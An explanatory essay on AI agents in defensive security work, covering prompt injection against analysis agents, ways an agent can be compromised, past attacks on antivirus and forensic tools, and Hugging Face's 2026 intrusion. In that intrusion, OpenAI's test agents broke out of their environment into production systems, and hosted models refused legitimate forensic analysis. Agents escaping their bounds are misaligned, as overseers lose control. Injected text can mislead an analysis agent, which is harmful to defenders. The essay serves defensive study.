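# AI agents for defensive security analysis, and whether to assume the agent itself can be compromised

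## What defenders use AI agents for, and what a threat model is

Defensive security analysis means finding out whether someone has attacked a computer system, what they did there, and where the system is still open to attack. The people who do this work are called the blue team, and they now give part of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it call tools, such as a command shell or a disassembler, over many steps.

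A security agent reads suspicious files, traces of break-ins and code from strangers, whereas an office assistant mostly reads what colleagues wrote. An attacker may have written any of the security agent's material, sometimes expecting an AI agent to read it.

### Four analysis tasks

Monitoring software raises an alert when something on a machine or network matches a rule, for example when someone logs in from a new country or a word processor starts a command shell. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Triage is the first sorting of alerts into those that need attention and those that do not, and it consists largely of looking things up, such as whose machine it is and whether the same program has run there before. An agent can make those queries and propose a verdict. Reports of software flaws need the same sorting. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*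 (2026), from the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds work on the PHP programming language, reports that since 1 July the project's security team had published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team validate reports and group those with a common cause, but "a person makes every call".

Taking apart a suspicious program is slow because most program files hold machine instructions instead of readable source code. The analyst uses a disassembler to turn the instructions into a symbolic listing, or a decompiler to try to rebuild an approximation of the original source. The analyst may also run the program in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it from affecting the rest of the machine or network, and watch which files it changes and which servers it contacts. An agent can use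 all of these tools to study a program written entirely by the attacker. It goes through the listing function by function, proposes a name for each, decodes hidden text and drafts a description of what the program does.

To reconstruct an intrusion, an analyst builds a timeline from logs of who logged in, which processes started and what left the network. The analyst wants to know how the intruder got in, how far they went and whether they are still there. The answer may be in a few dozen lines among millions, so the task suits an AI agent, which can keep reading without getting tired. Hugging Face did this kind of work when it investigated its July 2026 intrusion. The defender's own systems record the logs, but many of the fields, such as the user name, web address and browser name, contain whatever the visitor chose to send.

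Auditing source code means searching it for flaws before an attacker finds them. An audit may cover a whole program or only a pull request, a proposed change awaiting approval. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes both forms for the AI company's coding agent. A developer can run a command in the terminal, and an automated reviewer comments on every new pull request. At Anthropic, the reviewer caught a flaw in an internal tool that would have allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could have run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. The developers fixed it before the change went in. The share of code written by outsiders varies widely, from a small share when a team audits its own program to all of it when a team vets a free library before using it.

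### How useful the agents are

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran an early large test, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to August 2025. It asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the teams' code and the organisers' database. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The organisers had prepared 63 flaws, most of them handmade and based on old ones, so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. They also sent out 13 scanner alerts, 8 valid and 5 invalid, to test whether the systems could triage them.

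Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws, so older accounts give 77% and 61% for the final. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

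These totals are pooled, counting a flaw if any one of seven systems found it, and language models deserve only part of the credit. Every team also used fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks, and the runner-up, the security firm Trail of Bits, used models only where conventional tools fell short. Still, the systems were useful outside the competition. DARPA offered the finalists bonuses for finding flaws in important open-source packages, and by March 2026 they had found 83, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported.

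Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from the public, so that they could search their own software for real flaws rather than planted ones. In an update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

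Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published enough data to show how much checking reduces the raw count. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic projects from these results that the scan found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity, which assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. By the date of the update, it had told maintainers about an estimated 530, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

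The security writer Schneier was suspicious of this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost nobody had patched anything and that Anthropic would not release details, and he rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic says there were few patches because most of the usual 90 days for a fix had yet to run, and because volunteer maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked it to slow down. That is plausible, and a slow repair is no evidence against a flaw. The complaint about details is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot check the ten thousand flaws. Anthropic still extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

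The evidence from audits of PHP depends less on one company's count. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the language (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). On 21 October 2026, the project fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. A PHP developer working through the results of a conventional audit had seen the first signs of one of them in 2024. When a request hit the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody knew how to exploit this at the time, and work on a fix stalled for months. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported remote code execution from the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and Google's security firm Wiz reported more ways to attack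 it on 24 August.

According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Calif worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used both that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif used only generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. The PHP Foundation's chronology fits that view. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but by its account the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz made the full impact clear. The case is therefore strong evidence that skilled people working with agents can find serious flaws, but weaker evidence that agents can do so alone. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which traced back to an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

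All of these figures come from source code, where a claimed flaw can be tested fairly cleanly by feeding the program the bad input and seeing whether it breaks. There is no such test for the claim that a month of logs contains no sign of an intruder, or that a strange file is harmless. A good record in code audit therefore only partly carries over to analyzing logs and files.

Results also depend on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports on 23 matches of 15 minutes each, in which agents attacked and defended identical servers. The defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases. The figure fell to 23.9% when the server's services also had to stay available throughout, and to 15.2% when the agents had to keep attackers out as well. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, so these percentages are long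 out of date, but for any newer figure it still matters whether success means repairing a flaw or defending the server.

### One run of an agent

The program around the model, called the harness, builds the prompts, runs the tools and enforces the permissions. An analyst might give the harness an email attachment and ask whether the file is malicious.

The harness first assembles a prompt from its maker's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the analyst's request, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a request to list all readable text inside the attachment, the harness checks the call against its permission rules, may ask the analyst to approve it, and runs the command. It then appends the command's output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next reply may call for the disassembler, and the one after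 that for a search of the company's logs. This can go on for dozens of rounds, until the model replies with only prose, which is the report.

Balassone and colleagues printed the start of such a run. The defending agent first runs a command to find the server's current user, machine name and working directory, as a human administrator might on an unfamiliar computer. A counter beside the command shows that the session has so far sent 381,880 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the model, which has produced 17,721. The ratio is more than twenty to one, as one would expect from a loop that sends the earlier text again at every step.

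Outside text enters the prompt through tool output. Whoever made the attachment chose the readable text inside it, and after the first tool call that text is in the same prompt as the analyst's request. File names and library documentation also bring in outside text. If the harness connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for that purpose, whoever runs those tools supplies their descriptions. Text that enters at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the harness has shortened the record.

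### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted context. It works because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, from which it computes the next token. Harness developers add markers to distinguish the standing instructions, the user's request and tool output, and model developers train models to give these parts different weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model only tends to weight the parts as trained, because no separate mechanism in it enforces the distinction.

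Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. An attacker types part of a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a command that the database then carries out. Programmers learned to send the command and the surname separately, so that the database never interprets the surname. That remedy is hard to copy here, because a model has to interpret a file's contents to analyse it.

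The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, calls the inability to tell untrusted data from safe instructions "an inherent limitation" of frontier models in security work. "Inherent" may be too strong, as models do differ. The institute itself mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, noticed a crude hostile instruction in an open-source library and stopped, though other agents did not. Training and filtering evidently make such attacks less likely to succeed, but that gives a defender little reassurance against someone who can keep trying until an attempt works.

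An injection can also be a false statement of fact rather than an order, such as a comment that wrongly identifies a file as part of the company's own test suite. An agent cannot ignore all comments about a file's origin, because true ones are among the best evidence it has. The harness also cannot delete everything that looks like an instruction, because a hostile instruction inside a file is a finding the analyst wants to see.

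### Local harness, hosted model

Local analysis here means that the agent's tools run on the defender's own machines. The model may run there too, or it may run elsewhere. People often say that an agent "runs locally" in both cases, but the two have different consequences for privacy.

Usually, only the harness is local. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, are programs that open files and run commands on the analyst's computer, but the model runs on the provider's servers. Each prompt sent there includes the analyst's request and every file excerpt, log line and command output that the loop has gathered so far. In an investigation, this can include customers' names, internal addresses, unpublished source code and passwords accidentally written to a log. Files the agent never opens stay on the machine. A suspicious program may also stay there while a full listing of its instructions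 is sent to the provider. How long the provider keeps this data depends on the contract. Even the AI Cyber Challenge, which put its competitors in isolated networks, left a connection open to the model providers.

In a fully local setup, the defender runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware, and no prompts go to a provider. The defender needs suitable hardware, and also needs to take care with the agent's tools, because an agent that looks up a file's fingerprint on a public website or downloads a software package still reveals information about the case.

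Hosted models may also refuse defenders' requests, because providers build in safeguards against misuse for hacking and defenders' questions about malware resemble an attacker's. Anthropic runs a verification programme that exempts security professionals from some of these safeguards. Defenders who use a local model don't need anyone's permission, but they also go without the provider's monitoring.

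Choosing a local model over a hosted one makes little difference to prompt injection in principle. A local model still reads hostile text in the same sequence as its instructions, and its harness runs commands with the same access to the analyst's files. Running the model locally keeps the data from the provider, but an agent with a network connection can still leak it if the agent follows injected instructions.

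### Threat models

A threat model describes what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, how they might get in, and what the defender assumes is safe. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants money, has technical skill, and can use the best AI agents, either through a provider or on private hardware. This attacker is limited mainly by a shortage of human labour. Because the attacker seeks the highest total profit and does not care who the victims are, a large and varied set of systems is at risk. The attacker gets in through software flaws, especially in small or badly maintained programs. The model excludes nation-state capabilities, new breaks in cryptography, and privileged access to proprietary infrastructure.

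The conclusions depend on these choices. If each attempt costs almost nothing and any victim will do, an attack that fails nearly every time is still worth running, so defenders should expect many clumsy attacks. If the attacker instead wants the records of a single bank, that conclusion no longer follows, even though the technology is the same.

Every threat model has to assume that some components are safe, because an analyst who trusted neither the processor nor the operating system nor the screen could not analyse anything. The risky assumptions are the ones nobody wrote down. For example, a blue team may list its servers, laptops and staff accounts as things to protect, and think of the agent as the tool that monitors them. The team has then assumed that the agent is safe without considering whether it is.

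The reviewer's own machine needs a threat model that covers its saved passwords, its network access and the report that somebody will act on. This is easy to miss because agents now help write threat models for the software under review. For example, Anthropic's tools for security teams include a threat model builder, which maps a codebase and picks out likely targets so that the search can start there.

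### Three kinds of tool compromise

Tool compromise means that an attacker controls the analysis tool's reports, actions or components. Its three forms need different defences.

In a false report, the agent reaches or writes the conclusion the attacker wants, or gives up. An agent might accept a comment inside a piece of malware as fact and tell the analyst that the file is a harmless installer. People then close the alert and leave the intruder in place, even though the analyst's own computer is unharmed. Taking away the agent's permissions doesn't prevent this, because the agent can produce a false report without them.

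A hijacked action is one in which the agent runs commands or discloses secrets for the attacker. For example, the AI Now Institute got Claude Code and Codex to run a planted program during a security review. Permissions matter a great deal here because an agent that cannot reach the network or the analyst's passwords can disclose much less.

A tampered component is a scanner, plug-in, harness or model that someone altered, or that had a flaw, before the analysis began. For example, a plug-in's latest update may contain an attacker's code. The file under analysis may then be harmless, and handling it carefully will not help.

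One attack can combine these. An agent that runs an attacker's command may thereby install a tampered plug-in, which then falsifies every later report.

Assuming that the analysis agent itself can be compromised creates extra work for defenders. Isolation takes effort to set up, narrow permissions mean more interruptions, and a person who rechecks the agent's conclusions spends some of the hours the agent was supposed to save. A blue team that only scans its own code may gain little from these precautions. But if a team opens strangers' files all day on a laptop full of passwords, skipping them could lead to more damage than the intrusion under investigation. Defenders need to know which designs limit the damage when an agent has been misled, and when they can reasonably leave compromise of the agent out of the threat model.

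## Analysis tools that were attacked before language models

Hostile files caused problems for security tools long before any of the tools contained a language model. To inspect a file, a program has to parse it, or split it into parts according to the rules of its format. Many parsers are written in C or a similar language, where a program that miscalculates the length of some data can overwrite its own memory. An attacker can craft a file that exploits this mistake to run code on the machine.

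### Antivirus engines

An antivirus engine parses files in many formats, often before the user opens them. It also runs with high privileges, because it has to scan the whole system and remove malware. A bug in any of its parsers can therefore give an attacker control of the machine.

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy demonstrated this on Sophos's antivirus products in *Sophail*, his second paper on the company, which he announced on 5 November 2012. Sophos's software held every attempt to read or write a file until a privileged scanning process approved it. A mail program writes incoming messages to disk, so Ormandy could take over a computer by sending it an email, even if nobody opened it. A web page worked too, even in a browser with its own sandbox, because the scanner ran outside that sandbox.

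The attack used a flaw in the code for encrypted PDF documents. Such a document includes the length of its encryption key, and Sophos copied that many bytes into a space meant for five. The scanner had no way to ask the user for a password, so this code could only work on documents with a blank one, and Ormandy doubted that it had ever decrypted a file. The flaw still gave an attacker full control of a Mac, and Ormandy found it exploitable on Windows and Linux too. On Windows, Sophos also loaded a module into every running program, which defeated address randomisation, a protection that makes memory errors harder to exploit, so installing the antivirus product made other programs easier to attack.

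Ormandy sent Sophos a draft on 10 September 2012. By his account, the company confirmed the flaws within days but could not fix them all in one release, and it expected one repair to take until early 2013. It had first estimated six months for an earlier flaw that needed a one-line change. The paper is polemical, and its warning of a worm that spreads by email was a forecast, but the flaws were real. The CERT Coordination Center's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) listed them on the day of Ormandy's announcement. His advice to customers treated the antivirus product as part of their threat model. He recommended that they keep Sophos off the machines from which they ran their networks and rehearse switching it off everywhere at short notice.

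On 6 May 2017, Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero found a flaw in the malware-scanning engine that Microsoft ships with Windows, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017). The engine used an interpreter to evaluate anything resembling JavaScript, a language for web pages, and judge whether it was malicious. This interpreter ran untrusted code with the highest privileges on the machine and without a sandbox. A crafted file could arrive by email, instant message or website, and it took effect as soon as the engine scanned it.

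Microsoft (2017) released a fix on Monday 8 May. It had no reports of attacks using the flaw when it published its advisory. The update installed automatically on most machines within 48 hours, and users could confirm they had it by checking that the engine was version 1.1.13704.0 or later.

The repair removed one flaw but didn't change the engine's privileges. Microsoft addressed those later. According to its current documentation, its antivirus product Defender has been able to run in a sandbox since 26 October 2018. Microsoft's engineers split the engine in two. They moved the riskiest work, scanning untrusted files and unpacking archives, into a process with few privileges, which requests the data it needs from a privileged process. They kept disinfection, which tries to restore an infected program to its original state, on the privileged side so that an attacker who took over the scanner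 could not use disinfection to rewrite files. Dividing the engine was hard because Defender inspects files while other programs wait for them, and every exchange between the two processes adds delay.

The engineers wrote then that they had seen no real attacks aimed at Defender, but by 2026 there were some. A flaw nicknamed BlueHammer lets someone who already has some access to a machine gain full control of it through Defender. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, records that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw on 22 April to the list of those attackers are known to use. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns BlueHammer Flaw Is Now Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* that CISA later confirmed ransomware groups were using it.

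A pseudonymous researcher in dispute with Microsoft published a similar flaw, RoguePlanet, in June. Microsoft closed it with another engine update (WinFuture, *RoguePlanet*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) classes the flaw as a link-following error, in which a program opens a file path without properly checking where it leads. A sandbox around the parsers would probably not have helped, because the attacker exploits privileges that the rest of Defender has to keep. In September the same researcher released another exploit, ShieldCrash, which worked on fully patched machines (Arghire, *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*, 2026).

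### Cellebrite and the reliability of evidence

An attacker who takes over an antivirus engine mostly wants the computer it runs on, but with a forensic tool, the report may be more valuable. The Israeli firm Cellebrite sells software that police forces use to search phones. Its UFED program copies a phone's contents to a Windows computer, and its Physical Analyzer program parses the copy so that an examiner can browse it. In late 2020, Cellebrite announced that it could extract data from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, on unlocked phones. Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, replied on 21 April 2021 with *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021), an analysis of Cellebrite's own security that he signed with his username.

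Parsing untrusted data is nearly all that Cellebrite's software does, because each app on a phone controls what its own files contain. Marlinspike's team found that the software lacked standard protections and included video-handling libraries from 2012, for which more than a hundred security updates had since been released. The team reported that a single specially formatted file, in any app on the phone, could run code on the examiner's computer during a scan. That code could add or remove messages, photos and contacts in the report on that phone, in reports already on the computer and in any it produced later, with no telltale change in timestamps or checksums.

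A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and examiners use it to show that nobody has altered the file since. It is of little use if an attacker controls the computer that writes the report and computes the checksum, because the false report then gets a valid checksum too. One phone that compromised the computer could also make evidence unreliable in cases unrelated to its owner. A defendant could ask which phones the police had connected to the computer before theirs, and the police could not answer from the reports alone.

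Signal's video showed only that code from the phone can run on the examiner's computer, where the scan makes a message box appear. Such code could alter a report with ordinary programming, but Signal did not demonstrate this. It also did not publish the details of the flaws, but offered them to Cellebrite on condition that Cellebrite disclose the flaws it used to get into phones.

In *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack* (2021), Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at Stanford who had done unrelated consulting for Signal, argued that the hack's legal effects were probably small. She reported that Cellebrite quickly restricted what its software could do with iPhones. The company would not confirm that the change was related to Signal's discovery, and said it had found no case of anyone exploiting the flaw it had addressed. A defence lawyer in West Virginia asked for a new trial, citing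 Signal's post. Pfefferkorn expected such motions to fail without evidence that a particular machine or report was corrupt. Prosecutors usually have other evidence too, such as records from phone companies and online services.

She also pointed out that the police could extract the same phone's data with another company's tool and compare the results. Other tools surely have bugs, but nobody had shown that they shared this one. This check is useful as long as the phone is still available in its original state, but someone has to doubt the first report or run both tools every time.

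### The Binutils policy

Sophos and Microsoft accepted that their engines should withstand hostile files. The developers of GNU Binutils, a free collection of tools for building and examining programs, decided not to promise that. Some of the tools only inspect program files. One of these, objdump, includes a disassembler, and an analyst might well run it on malware.

On 7 April 2023, the maintainer Nick Clifton (2023) proposed a written security policy in *RFC*. Bugs in the inspection tools would not count as security bugs, because these tools do not create programs that anyone will run, and people should examine untrusted files in a sandbox. Such bugs would still get attention, but with lower priority than security flaws.

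Some developers objected. Richard Earnshaw of the chip designer Arm described a user who runs objdump on a file that corrupts the tool and makes it send a confidential document to a stranger. Poyarekar (2023), in *Re*, answered that this was no different in principle from running a stranger's script. Poyarekar wrote that an analysis tool should not crash, but that this was "a robustness issue, not a security one", and that a sandbox should provide the security.

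Paul Koning rejected the comparison, arguing that people who run a strange program have themselves to blame, but that they reasonably expect inspecting it to be as safe as opening a text file. Siddhesh Poyarekar (2023), in *RFC*, replied that it was fine to say Binutils should handle untrusted files, but that the project "is not in a position to make that claim".

Red Hat (2024), a software company that helps maintain the tools, explained the reasons for this answer. The inspection tools are C programs with a backlog of old problems, and they produce many memory errors when they read odd files. Red Hat accepted that attackers could trick someone into analysing a malicious file and so run code on that person's system, but argued that running the tools in a container or virtual machine deals with the danger. It also worried that each entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities,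 can make maintainers and distributors rush to copy a fix into older versions, even when the bug threatens hardly anyone.

The catalogue also led to a stricter version. On 6 May, Clifton (2026) complained in *RFC* that almost all recent CVE entries for Binutils described a tool crashing on fuzzed input. He proposed wording that treats the tools' input as trusted. Two other developers agreed the same day, and the wording is now in GNU Binutils' *Binutils Security Process*. Anyone who reports a bug that depends on a crafted file must now show that the bug crosses a trust boundary, for example by running code as another user or escaping from a sandbox.

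There is a good argument for this policy. A sandbox protects the user from flaws that nobody has found yet, which patches cannot do, and volunteers' time is better used on bugs that matter. But Koning's objection still has force, because examining files from strangers is one of the main uses of a disassembler. On a plain reading of the new wording, a flaw that lets a file run code with the analyst's permissions would not count as a security bug, even though those permissions may give access to saved passwords and evidence from other cases. The policy also protects only people who know about it. An agent may run objdump on a suspicious file without anyone having thought about isolation, unless the harness sandboxes all its tools by default.

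Other projects define security issues differently. According to Red Hat, the developers of GDB, a related debugging tool, were leaning towards treating memory errors during inspection as security issues.

### Parser flaws and prompt injection

An AI agent that analyses malware shares the two traits that made the Sophos scanner dangerous. It reads what attackers have written, and it often has the permissions of the person who started it. The older remedies therefore also apply to it. A developer can separate the part that reads hostile files from the part that changes anything on the machine, as Microsoft did. An examiner can use a fresh virtual machine for each case and store finished reports elsewhere, which would have contained the Cellebrite problem. A vendor can also state that its promises don't cover hostile input, as one has done for an AI code reviewer.

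Isolating the older tools, though, protected the machine better than it protected the accuracy of their reports. An attacker who takes over the scanning process inside Defender's sandbox cannot easily touch the rest of Windows, but could presumably still make the scanner report a malicious file as clean. False reports are the more pressing problem for a language model, because an attacker can cause one without taking over any process.

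The main difference between the two cases is in how they can be repaired. Sophos's PDF code copied too many bytes, and adding the right length check closes that flaw for every PDF. Patches can be incomplete, as one of PHP's was, and a large parser will have other flaws. Still, each flaw is a specific mistake in the code with a specific correction, and Microsoft could tell its customers which version contained the fix.

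A false comment in a malicious file can mislead a model even when the model's code has no bugs. The developer can measure how often a set of known deceptions succeeds and try to reduce that rate, but cannot identify a version that is safe from new deceptions.

A language model's misreadings are also harder to find than a parser's bugs. A faulty parser tends to crash on malformed files. Ormandy flipped bits at random and got hundreds of further test cases that crashed Sophos's software, and similar crashes led to the unwanted CVE entries for Binutils. A misled model, however, writes a report that looks like any other. Running a second model is a weaker check than running a second forensic tool, because the same plausible lie can easily mislead both models, while two companies' parsers are unlikely to contain the same programming error.

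## Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it used language models to detect an intrusion and then to work out what the intruder had done. Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to a server cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

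### The alert

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents these were. The company credited AI with detecting the intrusion. Its monitoring software collects telemetry, a running record of what machines and programs do, and a language model separates important events from routine activity. The company wrote that it caught the compromise by correlating those signals, which means connecting events that look minor on their own.

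A much longer account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Summaries of it describe a less successful detection but disagree about what went wrong. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of defence produced signals, but nobody combined them during the attack. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says the company's AI security agent combined the signals correctly but rated the result too low to alert the staff on call. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reads the timeline the same way and calls the failure "an escalation bug, not a blind spot".

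ZenML's version fits the first notice better. One of the fixes listed in that notice ensures that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The attack was busiest on Saturday, 11 July, and the agents' activity ended the following Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

A model that triages alerts can therefore recognise an attack and still be of little use if it gets the severity wrong. None of these accounts suggests that the agents deceived the model into its low rating, but the effect for the people on call was much the same, because an alert below the threshold does not page them.

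### Reconstructing the attack

The agents ran the intrusion from outside Hugging Face's network, using a workspace they had taken over after a customer of the cloud provider Modal left it open to the internet. While forcing the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that workspace. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's description of how investigators then turned the log entries into a list of commands and matched them with the platform's own records.

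The interactive replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* covers 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed and led nowhere. According to Hatagale, only 56 of them, or 0.3%, sent data out. An investigator who read 99% of the entries could in principle have missed all 56.

Hugging Face used analysis agents to read the whole log. The agents rebuilt the timeline and extracted indicators of compromise, such as addresses and file names, that a defender can search for elsewhere. They also listed the credentials the intruder had touched and tried to separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but that is its own estimate rather than a timed comparison, and the detailed timeline came out eleven days after the first notice. Still, the company considered it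 impractical to reconstruct so many actions by hand, which seems reasonable.

The most convincing result is that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face eventually used, helped decode hidden data. The agents had split stolen data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, so many of the secrets in the logs were unreadable. GLM-5.2 worked out the scheme and recovered the key, which the agents had left scattered across their own logs. With the key, the team found about four times as many secrets as a plain text search had, according to noze. Most were access tokens.

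The company can check this result without trusting the model, as easily as it could test a claimed software flaw. The right key produces tokens that the company can look up in its own systems, while a wrong key produces gibberish.

No equally simple test can show whether an action was a decoy. The later accounts hardly mention decoys. Elastic, a security software maker, instead lists signs of an automated attacker that Hugging Face's responders noticed: the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and produced large amounts of incoherent input. Some of the apparent decoys may have come from agents that had lost track of what they were doing.

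The list of stolen credentials mattered most in practice, because any credential missing from it could have let the intruder back in. According to ZenML, Hugging Face went beyond the list by also replacing credentials for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed and rebuilding its compromised core clusters from scratch. These precautions took a lot of effort, but they would have worked even if the analysis agents had overlooked something.

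### Why the hosted models refused

The team turned to GLM-5.2 after first trying hosted models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. To analyse the attack, the investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and the provider's safeguards blocked these requests. Hatagale writes that the models refused a large part of the work, so some requests evidently got through.

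The safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. That rule is crude, but the provider has little information for telling defenders from attackers, since an attacker can also claim to be investigating an incident.

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, to redirect cybersecurity questions from Fable to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback only helps if the older model will do the work, and Hugging Face got refusals from Opus too.

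The team then moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The team used a version that Nvidia had quantised, meaning that its parameters were stored less precisely to save memory. Hugging Face reports that refusals no longer held up the investigation, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's environment.

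Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable local model "vetted and ready before an incident". noze recommends also naming the fallback model in the incident response plan. This is good advice, but Hugging Face was unusually well placed to improvise, as an AI company with its own servers and staff who could set up a large model quickly. Its experience with GLM-5.2 doesn't show whether a much smaller model would be enough for an organisation without such hardware, a question one reader raised in a comment on the notice.

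### The case for safeguards

Hugging Face complained that its own work had to comply with usage policies while the attacker's did not. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its feedback on to the providers. At the time, the company suspected that the attack came from either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions. In fact, OpenAI had turned off some of its own models' restrictions for a test.

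The intrusion is also an argument for safeguards. OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous security work, to measure what the models could do. It says these classifiers would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. In preliminary experiments with the harness and standing instructions that Codex customers get, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Codex also has an optional second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run, and OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested.

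OpenAI ran these experiments itself after the event, and they concern different kinds of protection. Standing instructions and a reviewer of tool calls restrain what an agent does, but they need not stop an investigator from submitting a log and asking what it means. A classifier that judges the content of a request may well block that request. Relaxing the classifiers could still cost providers much of their protection, because an attacker who rents a model can often supply their own harness and instructions. The provider then depends much more on classifiers and on the model's own refusals.

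How much those refusals hinder attackers depends on what other models they can use. GLM-5.2 was good enough to decode the agents' hidden data, and criminals can download it as easily as Hugging Face did. As open-weight models improve, refusals from hosted models hinder attackers less but still delay defenders during an emergency. The refusals do keep some capability from attackers as long as the best hosted models are better than the open-weight ones.

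Providers have responded by verifying users. According to the security company Vectra AI, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the incident. The programme, much like Anthropic's verification programme, gives people who do legitimate security work access to models with weaker filters. Vectra AI says that reduced refusals were also part of the setup behind the intrusion. This is a fair warning that weaker filters carry risk, but asking a model to explain some code is different from leaving hundreds of agents to work unattended.

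Trusted access is probably the easiest remedy for a team without its own hardware, provided the team enrols before it needs help. Trusted access doesn't offer the second benefit Hugging Face reported, because the logs still go to the provider.

### What a local model does not protect

Moving to GLM-5.2 did not address prompt injection. Much of the material consisted of commands, so the analysis agents were reading thousands of instructions that the attacking agents had written for other programs. The first notice and the summaries by noze, ZenML and Hatagale don't mention any text aimed at the analysts' models, or any search for such text.

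A hijacked analysis agent could have done serious harm, since the agents were handling stolen credentials, and decoding more as they went, while the company was still replacing them. Because the model ran inside its own environment, Hugging Face could say that no credentials had left that environment. The notice does not describe the agents' network access or permissions, so it is unclear whether a misled agent could have sent credentials out.

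Switching to a more compliant model may also remove some accidental protection. A model that is reluctant to work with attack commands will sometimes refuse a hostile instruction in a file for the same reason.

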